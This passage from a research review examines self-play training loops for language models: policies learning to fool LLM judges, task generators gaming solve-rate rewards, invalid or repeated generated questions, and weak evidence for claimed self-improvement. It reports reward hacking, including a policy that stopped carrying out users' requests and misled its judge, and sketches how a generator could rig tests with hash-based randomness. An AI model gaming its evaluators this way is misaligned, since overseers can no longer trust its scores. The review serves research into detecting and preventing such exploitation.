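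The same model is both policy and judge here, so the judge changes during training if the updated model judges the second iteration, which Zhou doesn't specify. But the main finding also holds with a fixed judge. When Zhou scored the answers with the original model, frozen before training, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model, because the policy's wrong answers had become more convincing. Since the questions were fixed, the experiment is at most evidence about a policy and judge adapting to each other, and doesn't show what happens when a task generator adapts too.

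The effect was much smaller when the policy could reason normally. In those tests, accuracy before training was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. The judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers in one of them, but there were few wrong answers. The effect is also less consistent than the Qwen3 results suggest. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs, but not in the other two.

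### Whether other judges catch the same errors

If the policy had learned only one judge's quirks, an outside judge would reject its new errors. Zhou tested this by giving the 4B model's answers to judges that were not used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
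| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although Llama's rate rose far less than the others. The strict ensemble in the last row accepts an answer only if all three judges accept it, yet it accepted 0.55 of the wrong ones. If the judges erred independently, it would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47. The table shows the run with the lowest ensemble rate, and the average over three runs was 0.65.

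Much of this blind spot seems to have existed before training, although Zhou describes it as one that self-play builds. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the ensemble would have accepted only 24% of the wrong answers before training, but it accepted 44%. So the judges shared many errors from the start, and training raised the ensemble's rate largely by raising each judge's rate.

Using the ensemble as the training reward didn't help either. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 0.41 to 0.73. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the ensemble also rose, from 0.56 to 0.85, while true accuracy did not change.

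### How quickly policies learn to exploit a judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate, frozen judges, which removed the doubt about changing weights. Wang first trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps against eight judges from four model families, in 12 pairings and 42 runs. The reward was based on the judge's relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

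To measure exploitation, Wang calculated a *fooled fraction*:

(share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

The fooled fraction is 0 at the start and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted about 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 86% late in training, a fooled fraction of about 0.8. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, whose accuracy on 200 held-out problems was 0.33 before training. The judge's skill, measured before training, is the chance that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

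| Judge | Judge's skill | Accuracy at step 150 | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 17 | 0.82 |
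| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 49 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the judge ended up accepting every answer from a policy that was almost always wrong. Under the best judge, accuracy held steady. Across all 12 pairings, average accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting level.

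Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but in the four of those that Wang checked, the policy had mostly become less random. Training samples involve some randomness, so a policy often misses problems that it solves when it always picks its most likely next word. Becoming less random can therefore raise its accuracy without it learning to solve new problems. With the 1.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, for instance, accuracy on random samples rose by 0.23, but accuracy without randomness rose by only 0.035, too little to distinguish from zero.

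Wang then ran the same training with true rewards to test whether the judges had caused the lack of improvement. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054, so the training could improve it, but hadn't with the judges' rewards. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so the judges may not explain why it failed to improve. They do seem to explain why it got worse under the weaker judges, since it finished at 0.32 with true rewards and at 0.09 or below with the two smallest judges in the table.

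The study mainly tested whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. Wang measured the lead by comparing the judge's skill with the policy's accuracy, and chose two comparisons for which these explanations predict different results. The 3B Qwen judge has a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge has over the 1.5B policy. If the lead determined how quickly a policy fools its judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B policy, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner. The second comparison gave a result in the same direction.

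The evidence across all 12 pairings is weaker. The late fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with its lead, and only the first was distinguishable from zero. The correlations for the onset were 0.51 and 0.15, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. A judge's skill is therefore some guide to how far a policy will eventually exploit it, but it has not been shown to predict when exploitation begins. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study hardly tests policies that are clearly more capable than their judges.

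The errors were ordinary. Wang collected 220 answers that had fooled the judges, and an AI agent classified the first mistake in each. It was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. One answer that fooled the 7B judge was correct until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. In most pairings, the wrong answers that passed were shorter than those that didn't, and Zhou also found that the errors his judges accepted became shorter. A filter for long or strange-looking text would have missed most of these wrong answers.

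### Whether a stronger judge solves the problem

Wang's results partly support using a better judge as a remedy. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had late fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested larger judges on open-ended requests. They chose a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, and used these smaller judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy ended with severe reward hacking when trained with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the hacking and let the policies reach a higher peak score from the gold judge, but neither judge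 size nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented it.

Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to work much better, and the gold judge's scores rose throughout training. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers from one of the best-scoring policies, they found that it had stopped carrying out users' requests and had learned to mislead the gold judge too. The same policy won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This is a problem for any independent score that depends on a language model, including J-Zero's scores on open-ended benchmarks, because a grader that played no part in training may still have the same weaknesses as the judge that did.

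High accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a judge will be reliable in training either. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than a 4B judge with reasoning, but training a policy with it gave much worse results. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that in mathematics, model-based verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed sets of answers but easier for policies to exploit. The rule-based verifiers, however, rejected some correct answers, especially those from stronger policies.

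A policy can improve under an imperfect judge before it starts to exploit that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy's accuracy started just below the judge's, which was about 0.67. It peaked at 0.726, compared with 0.773 for training on true rewards, and then declined while the reward kept rising. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the exploitation began sooner. They point out that a developer without correct answers could not see the peak and so would not know when to stop training. Adding a second player that argued against each answer raised the peak to 0.747 and kept accuracy near it for longer.

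Zhou's best remedy was to make the 4B judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to work out the problem for itself. A variant in which the judge never saw the policy's answer worked equally well as a training reward. Across three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, although the policy's accuracy did not improve.

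This remedy requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, while the same model solved about 21% when it acted as the policy and had to use the restricted answer format. Few developers will have a judge that is so much better than a policy working at full strength. On a set of programming problems, a 1.7B judge did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, while an 8B judge did better. The method also depends on matching one answer against another, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or advice.

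### When the judge shares the policy's weights

Most of these experiments either used a frozen judge or got the same result with one. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured the added effect of a changing judge. One Llama-3.1-8B model answered questions about safety and judged its own answers, so every update to the policy also changed the judge. GPT-5 was the outside grader.

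The loop worked when the judge was reliable enough. With its verdicts unaltered, the judge agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers at the start and 91.1% after three iterations, and answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. When Zhu and colleagues reversed some of the judge's correct verdicts, initial agreement dropped to 72.1%, and answer quality fell by 13.3 points instead of rising.

In a second version of the corrupted run, the judge stayed frozen after the first update. Both versions began with the same update, so any later difference came from the judge. Quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge kept changing and by only 0.1 when it was frozen. With much heavier corruption, it fell by a further 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. The bad verdicts did little lasting harm by themselves, at least at the milder level. Most of the damage came from updates that made the model a worse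 judge, so it gave worse verdicts for the next update.

J-Zero blocks this route by keeping its judge in separate weights and training it on pairs that no judge has labelled. Its policy can still exploit the judge's errors between updates.

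## The case that the supply of tasks is the weak point

Some researchers argue that loops fail mainly because the task generator drifts towards tasks that have no right answer or teach the policy nothing new, and the task gate accepts them. An evaluator can only be right about an answer if the task has a right answer. The question "A right triangle has sides of 6 and 8. How long is the third side?" doesn't have one, because the answer is 10 if those are the two short sides and about 5.3 if 8 is the longest side. A vote on this question shows only which reading the policy follows most often. Other tasks are sound but useless, because the policy has already practised the same thing many times.

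### Why the solve rate cannot separate hard tasks from broken ones

Most loops reward the task generator according to the policy's solve rate, the share of its attempts that succeed. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse rewards of the form

*r*(*s*) = *s*ᵃ(1 − *s*)ᵇ

where *s* is the solve rate and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The reward is zero for tasks that the policy always or never solves. In between, it peaks where *a*/*s* = *b*/(1 − *s*), which gives

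best solve rate for the generator = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the generator does best with tasks that the policy solves half the time, which is also R-Zero's target. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the best solve rate for the generator falls to 0.2.

A real loop has to estimate the solve rate from a few attempts, and this changes the target. Wei and colleagues train one model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. A valid bug earns 1 − 1.8*s* if some of the repair attempts succeed and others fail, and −0.8 if they all succeed or all fail. This seems to favour bugs that the policy almost never fixes. But with eight attempts, a bug that it fixes 1% of the time would usually defeat all of them and earn −0.8. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average reward is

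1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

which is highest at *p* ≈ 0.26, not far from the figure of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give.

These formulas don't depend on why an attempt failed. If half of the policy's answers to the triangle question are 10 and half are 5.3, R-Zero gives the question the full difficulty reward, just as it would a well-posed problem on which half the answers agree.

### How a task generator could win without teaching anything

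Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of strategy that would give a very capable task generator its maximum reward without teaching the policy anything useful.

In the more extreme case, the generator controls the solve rate directly. If it writes the tests for a software task, it can write one that passes at random with the ideal probability, whatever the policy does. Requiring the test to give the same result every time would not prevent this. The test could compute its result from a hash of the submitted code, which is always the same for identical code but differs unpredictably between two repairs. If the generator could not change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and make the rest of the code too obscure for the policy to find it.

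Wei and colleagues call the other strategy tunnel vision. The tasks are sound, but the generator makes them harder in only one way, for example by adding digits to a multiplication problem or chaining more steps. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a chain of 13 steps about a quarter of the time. If the policy improves to 95% per step, the generator can lengthen the chain to 27 steps, which brings the solve rate back to about a quarter. The generator's reward stays at its maximum, and the policy never practises anything else.

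These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues doubt that a model unaware of its own situation would find the more extreme ones. The failures in their experiments were milder. When they simply asked the model to insert bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. They got better results by telling it to delete whole pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history.

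Their loop also tests each bug before training on it. Enough tests must pass on the original code, some of those must fail once the bug is added, and undoing the change to each file on its own must make at least one failing test pass. After 150 training steps, the model had gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It also did better than a model trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated.

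Wei and colleagues then removed the solve rate from the generator's reward, so that a bug earned 1 for passing these checks and −1 for failing them. The results were almost as good. They suspect that a solve rate from so few attempts is too noisy to teach the generator much. At least in this system, careful checks on real code seem to have mattered more than rewarding the right difficulty. They advise basing tasks on large amounts of real data and keeping the generator close to its original instructions, which deliberately limits how well it learns to play the game.

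### What happened to R-Zero's questions

R-Zero's task gate keeps questions on which the policy's answers partly agree. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this favours ambiguous questions, which R-Zero's developers had expected it to remove. The researchers sampled 200 questions from each round and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was only 27.6% among the fifth-round questions that passed the gate. A likely reason is that the policy's answers agree on many clear questions, so the gate rejects those questions as too easy, while ambiguous questions split the answers and pass.

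To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same 4B model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions shared 766 valid questions, while the other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model averaged 46.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions, and 49.9 after training on the repaired set. The stronger model may have improved the questions in other ways, but it had instructions to keep the topic and change the difficulty as little as possible.

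They also ran R-Zero for ten rounds, more than twice as long as its developers had. It peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, well below its starting score. Invalid questions may have started the decline, but they cannot explain all of it, because the valid share had recovered slightly to 49.0% by the tenth round. By then the majority vote was failing too, giving the correct answer to only 2% of the valid questions.

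Li, Huang and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, adds a check for validity. Before the loop starts, they train the policy to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. During the loop, a question fails if at least five of nine replies are "INVALID". A frozen copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others and rejects repeats. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in the tenth round, and at least 94.5% of its questions were valid from the fourth round onwards. Without the validity check, the system collapsed late in training. Without the check for repeats, it declined less and stayed above the base model.

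R-Quest also gives some support for co-adaptation. Over five rounds, its best mathematics average was 51.6 when the validity check changed with the policy and 49.9 when it stayed frozen. But the changing check also received supervision from outside the loop, since every round mixed in some of the examples that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled.

### Training with and without the gate

Pu and colleagues make the strongest claim for this view. They argue that a loop stays stable under any of the rewards they tested if a strict gate admits only programs that pass the two-run check to the pool. Without the gate, they argue, none of those rewards is enough to keep the loop stable.

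They also varied the rewards. A grounded reward uses the interpreter's output as the correct answer. The ungrounded reward for the policy is agreement among its own answers, and the one for the task generator depends on how often the policy fails to match the output that the generator itself gave for its program. The table gives the accuracy for all seven combinations they ran, with a simpler "twin" task in the last column.

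| Gate | Task generator's reward | Policy's reward | Python task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claimed output | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
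| Off | Own claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The Python results fit the claim well. With the gate on, a policy that never saw a correct answer did almost as well as one graded against the true output, but with the gate off, even grading against true outputs didn't help. Pu and colleagues explain that the ungated pool filled with programs whose printed output depended on things like the random order of items in a set, so matching the recorded output was partly luck. This is a better explanation of why the policy stopped learning than of why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero.

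The twin task removes this kind of ambiguity because every expression that has a value has exactly one. The policy has to work out the value of an expression in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ADD(x, y)) means "if x is greater than y, subtract y from x; otherwise add them", so it equals 3 when x is 5 and y is 2. The gate here rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 test inputs, for instance by dividing by zero.

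On the twin task, the policies with grounded rewards did not collapse when the gate was off. They scored 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 0.53 before training. With only 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so neither is clearly different from the starting score, and 0.58 is not clearly worse than the gated scores of 0.60 to 0.63. The claim that no reward is enough without the gate therefore holds for Python but not for the twin task.

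Pu and colleagues reply that the small language replaces the gate, because it cannot produce a task with two possible outputs. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the contrast between gates and rewards. The Python gate runs every program, so even the loop that rewards agreement gets outside information about each task. R-Zero's gate relies on the policy's own answers, and it made the mix of questions worse. Reliable outside information seems to be what matters, and it can reach the loop through the gate, the reward or the design of the tasks.

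The twin task also shows that bad tasks and bad rewards can combine to cause a collapse. Without the gate, the policies that learned from agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18, even though no expression was ambiguous. Policies with grounded rewards held steady under the same conditions, and restoring the gate also prevented the collapse.

In the ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, Pu and colleagues also found that the policy collapsed faster when the task generator's reward used the true outputs than when it used the generator's own claims. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that access to the true outputs leads the generator to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the policy's answers converge more quickly, even if those answers are wrong. Only the speed differed, since both runs ended near zero. On the twin task, the policy ended with a higher score with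 the grounded generator (0.38) than with the ungrounded one (0.18). The paradox is therefore a reason not to assume that better information for the generator always helps, but the evidence that it does harm comes mainly from one task.

A strict execution gate also leaves some useless tasks in the pool. For example, a program that calculates a long checksum and prints the remainder after dividing by four would pass every time. A policy that could only guess would be right about a quarter of the time, so the task would look usefully hard. The gate also does not keep new tasks coming, so Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding some from outside; loosening the gate did not help.

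### Valid problems that teach nothing

Formal proof is a good test of whether validity is enough. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a compiler checks every step of a proof, so a wrong proof cannot earn a reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) that the task generator could still go wrong.

They began with 3,323 theorems and tried to prove as many as possible with a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In each round of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the generator sees every theorem that the policy has not yet proved and writes an easier problem related to it. The policy makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new problem. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores each new problem for how closely it relates to its target and how clearly it is written. The generator's reward is

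(1 − solve rate) × guide's score

but it is zero if the policy never solves the problem, or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

Without the guide, the generator learned to exploit the solve rate. Over 80% of its problems eventually took the form "prove A or B or C", often with many more alternatives, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The statements also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The policy could solve many of these problems, so it had more to train on than with the guide, but they did little to help it prove the original theorems. With the guide, the problems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals.

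Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of theorems proved at least once and used the curves to estimate where each method would level off.

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated limit of 67.1%, which is 7% above reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone |
| No guide | Estimated limit of 65.5%; the problems became long and convoluted |
| Generator not trained | Worse than the version without a guide; the policy soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote |
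| No guide, and generator not shown the unproved theorems | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Showing the generator the unproved theorems seems to have mattered more than the guide, which gives the method its name. The guide raised the estimated limit by only 1.6 points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. The version without the guide was still well ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide may matter more in longer runs, because the worst problems appeared only after about 4 million generated outputs. The untrained, fixed generator soon ran out of useful problems, which supports the case for letting tasks change.

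The full method eventually proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the model did with four attempts per theorem. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had eight attempts at every theorem in each of about 200 rounds and trained on its successes. The proofs are certainly correct, but the policy was trained to prove these same theorems, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

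The supply of tasks can also fail because of how the policy learns. When Bailey and colleagues trained the policy with CISPO, which compares answers within a group as GRPO does, the policy's outputs quickly lost their variety. It then solved most problems either every time or never. The generator gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning, and training with generated problems did no better than CISPO without them.

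### The same task in different words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only wording within the current batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) show in *R-Diverse* that this penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. They call this a diversity illusion and attribute it to two kinds of repetition that the penalty misses. The generator can reuse questions from earlier rounds, and it can write questions that look different but need the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits can have the same solution as one about the wheels of different vehicles. When GPT-4o compared R-Zero's new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

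Li, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of R-Zero. The five most common types of question made up 17% of the training sample in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's wording measure had split the largest type into 22 clusters. Each question's penalty is its cluster's share of the batch, so this split makes the penalty much weaker. If 44 questions in a batch of 200 were really the same, each should have a penalty of 0.22. If they were divided evenly among 22 clusters, each would have a penalty of only 0.01.

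R-Diverse compares solutions instead of wording. A separate model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variable names in place of chickens or wheels. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar methods get similar lists. The loop stores these lists from every round and penalizes a new question by

0.5 × (highest similarity to any stored question − 0.5) + 0.5 × (average similarity to all stored questions − 0.25)

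and counts either bracket as zero if it is negative. A question with a highest similarity of 0.8 and an average of 0.35 would get a penalty of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The loop also applies R-Zero's penalty within each batch, using the new measure, and mixes old questions into the policy's training so that it doesn't forget them.

With the 4B model, R-Diverse's mathematics average rose in each of five iterations, from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero's peaked at 49.1 in the third iteration and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Without the penalty based on earlier rounds and the replay of old questions, R-Diverse reached 49.6. Without the comparison of solutions, it reached 50.5.

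*OCNR* (2026) also rewards novelty, but measures it using the policy's internal representations. It trains a small detector on the representations of problems the policy has already trained on, and penalizes the generator for new problems that the detector recognizes. The paper reports that this prevents the usual decline and consistently improves performance on mathematics and coding.

Both methods gained much less when Li, Huang and colleagues ran them alongside R-Quest. The table shows each method's best mathematics average over five rounds.

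| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B (Llama-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

In its developers' tests on the Qwen model, R-Diverse led R-Zero by 3.5 points, but it led by only 0.7 in this comparison. OCNR led R-Zero by 0.5 on Qwen and fell slightly behind it on the other model. The comparison comes from a team with a competing method, but the team evaluated all the methods the same way. Comparing best scores also misses the main benefit of a method that mostly prevents a later decline.

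Novelty is a limited goal because a meaningless question can be very novel. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) addresses this by multiplying two rewards. It sorts questions into a fixed set of topic clusters and gives a higher reward to those in rarely used clusters, but the product is zero unless between 50% and 90% of the policy's answers agree. This should remove many of the questions that split the policy's answers, although a question would still pass if the answers that agree are wrong.

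Too much pressure for variety can also slow learning. R-Quest did worse when it compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, even though its questions were more varied. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check was rejecting harder versions of familiar problems, which the policy still needed.

### Anchoring tasks to human examples

R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, takes a more direct approach and gives the generator real questions to imitate. It samples 1% or 5% (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Each time the generator writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. With no examples, it works as in R-Zero and can explore freely. The policy also trains on the human examples, and their rewards carry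 extra weight.

The table shows average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full collection.

| Method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

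Even the 1% version beat R-Zero by 1.7 and 1.4 points, and for the larger model the 5% version did slightly better than training on everything. But this comparison can't show that better tasks caused the gains. Both the generator and the policy receive the human examples, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary training on correct answers.

### What the remedies import

Almost all of these remedies depend on something that the loop did not produce.

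| Remedy | What it guards against | What comes from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues' execution gate | Programs that fail or have unstable output | A Python interpreter |
| Wei and colleagues' bug checks | Bugs that don't break anything or that tests can't detect | Real software projects and the means to run them |
| R-Quest | Invalid and repeated questions | A stronger model's labels and answers, used before and during the loop |
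| Self-Guided Self-Play | Irrelevant or convoluted problems | Target theorems, the Lean compiler and a scoring prompt that people refined by hand |
| R-Diverse | Repeated methods of solution | A code-writing model and a model that compares code |
| OCNR | Problems like those already used | No extra data or model in its published description |
| R-Few | Drift away from real questions | Thousands of human questions with answers |

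These outside inputs serve different purposes. An interpreter or proof compiler can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether the task is worth learning. Human questions and target theorems show what is worth learning. The models in R-Diverse can detect when a method is repeated, but they can't detect an impossible question. OCNR relies most on the loop's own history, which can show that a problem is new but not that it makes sense.

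Some of the checks are themselves learned evaluators and share the usual weaknesses of such evaluators. The generator could learn to write bad questions that R-Quest's policy accepts or that Bailey and colleagues' guide scores highly. There is little sign of this so far. The guide's scores stayed high for about 200 rounds while the problems remained simple and readable. But the guide was frozen throughout, and Bailey and colleagues expect it will need to learn too for harder targets, because the kinds of problem that help will change as the policy improves. The loop would then have a third changing part, and its developers would need to know whether the guide was getting better at choosing problems or just more lenient.

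## The case that reported gains need stronger evidence

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) argue in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that many papers on recursive self-improvement don't give enough evidence to tell whether their reported gains are real. Recursive self-improvement is the idea that each improvement to an AI system should help it make the next one. Researchers who ask which part of a loop fails or deserves the credit usually assume that the gains are real. A higher score on a good test can show that the final system is better than the initial one, but not that the gains built up over the rounds or that a second run would produce them again. It also can't show that the loop has become better at improving, because the system and its method of improvement change together.

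Each of these claimed improvements needs an audit, meaning an independent score of that particular improvement. If the audit's grader makes the same systematic errors as the loop's evaluator, the audit's score will contain those errors too.

### How useless changes can raise the score

Suppose that a loop tests an initial system, then tests a series of proposed changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens if none of the changes makes any difference, a case they call a null loop. Every version then has the same true performance, and

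measured score = true performance + error

where the errors are independent draws from one distribution.

The loop accepts proposal number *i* only if it has the highest of the *i* + 1 scores so far, counting the initial system's. All the versions are equally good, so each of these scores is equally likely to be the highest, and the chance of acceptance is 1/(*i* + 1). After *N* proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

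1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

The loop ends with the version that had the luckiest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then

expected apparent gain = *σ* × *m*

where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution.

For 99 useless proposals, the sum is about 4.2 and *m* is 2.51. If the noise is 2 points, the loop will accept about four changes and show a gain of about five points, although the true gain is zero. An audit with unbiased errors would find no gain on average. The false gain grows slowly with the number of proposals, from about 4 points for 25 to 6.5 for 1,000. Two points is a realistic amount of noise, roughly what a system that passes half its tasks would show on a fresh set of 625 pass-or-fail tasks.

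A loop's score can rise simply because the loop keeps the best of many noisy results, even if the policy has not exploited a judge and the tasks are all sound. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of their best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

Loops that train with GRPO don't usually accept or reject each update, but their developers face a similar problem when they choose which checkpoint to report. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the noise is 1 point, the best will score about 1.5 points above their average. That gap is as large as some reported differences between self-play methods, but far too small to explain the rise in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.71 that Pu and colleagues measured in their gated Python loop.

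The null loop is a reference point, not an estimate of score inflation in real systems. When every version takes the same test, an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores, so it doesn't help one version beat another. If the errors in their scores were identical, the null loop would accept nothing. But a real loop may use earlier results to write proposals that suit the particular test questions, which can inflate the score further. Developers can estimate this inflation in their own system by running it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

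### What 114 studies reported

To find out how often researchers report such checks, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, including 153 from that year. They kept the 114 in which researchers ran a loop, tested the result and claimed an improvement. The researchers described their own loop as recursive self-improvement in 90 of these papers and mentioned the idea only as motivation in the other 24.

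Chen, Zhu and Zheng then recorded which tests each paper reported. The table gives the results for the 90 studies, next to those for a random sample of 29 of the 114 that human readers checked.

| Evidence reported | 90 studies | Checked sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Some test beyond the development tasks, including partly separate ones | 90% | 83% |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
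| Audited scores across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| Internal and audited scores for the same rounds | 11% | – |
| Audits of two or more runs of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |
| A comparison method with the same budget | 37% | 34% |
| A control with useless or randomized feedback | 19% | 28% |
| A rule for accepting changes that allows for noise | 19% | 14% |

Most of the 90 studies tested the final system on something other than its development tasks, but the separation was often incomplete. In 14 studies, the test tasks also helped to choose a checkpoint or some other part of the result. Five studies kept only part of their main result separate, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop. Nine reported no outside test.

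Repeated runs were much rarer. In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers reported only one run or did not say how many they did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that repeating a whole loop is expensive when each run trains models. Still, a single run can't show whether the next one would also produce a gain.

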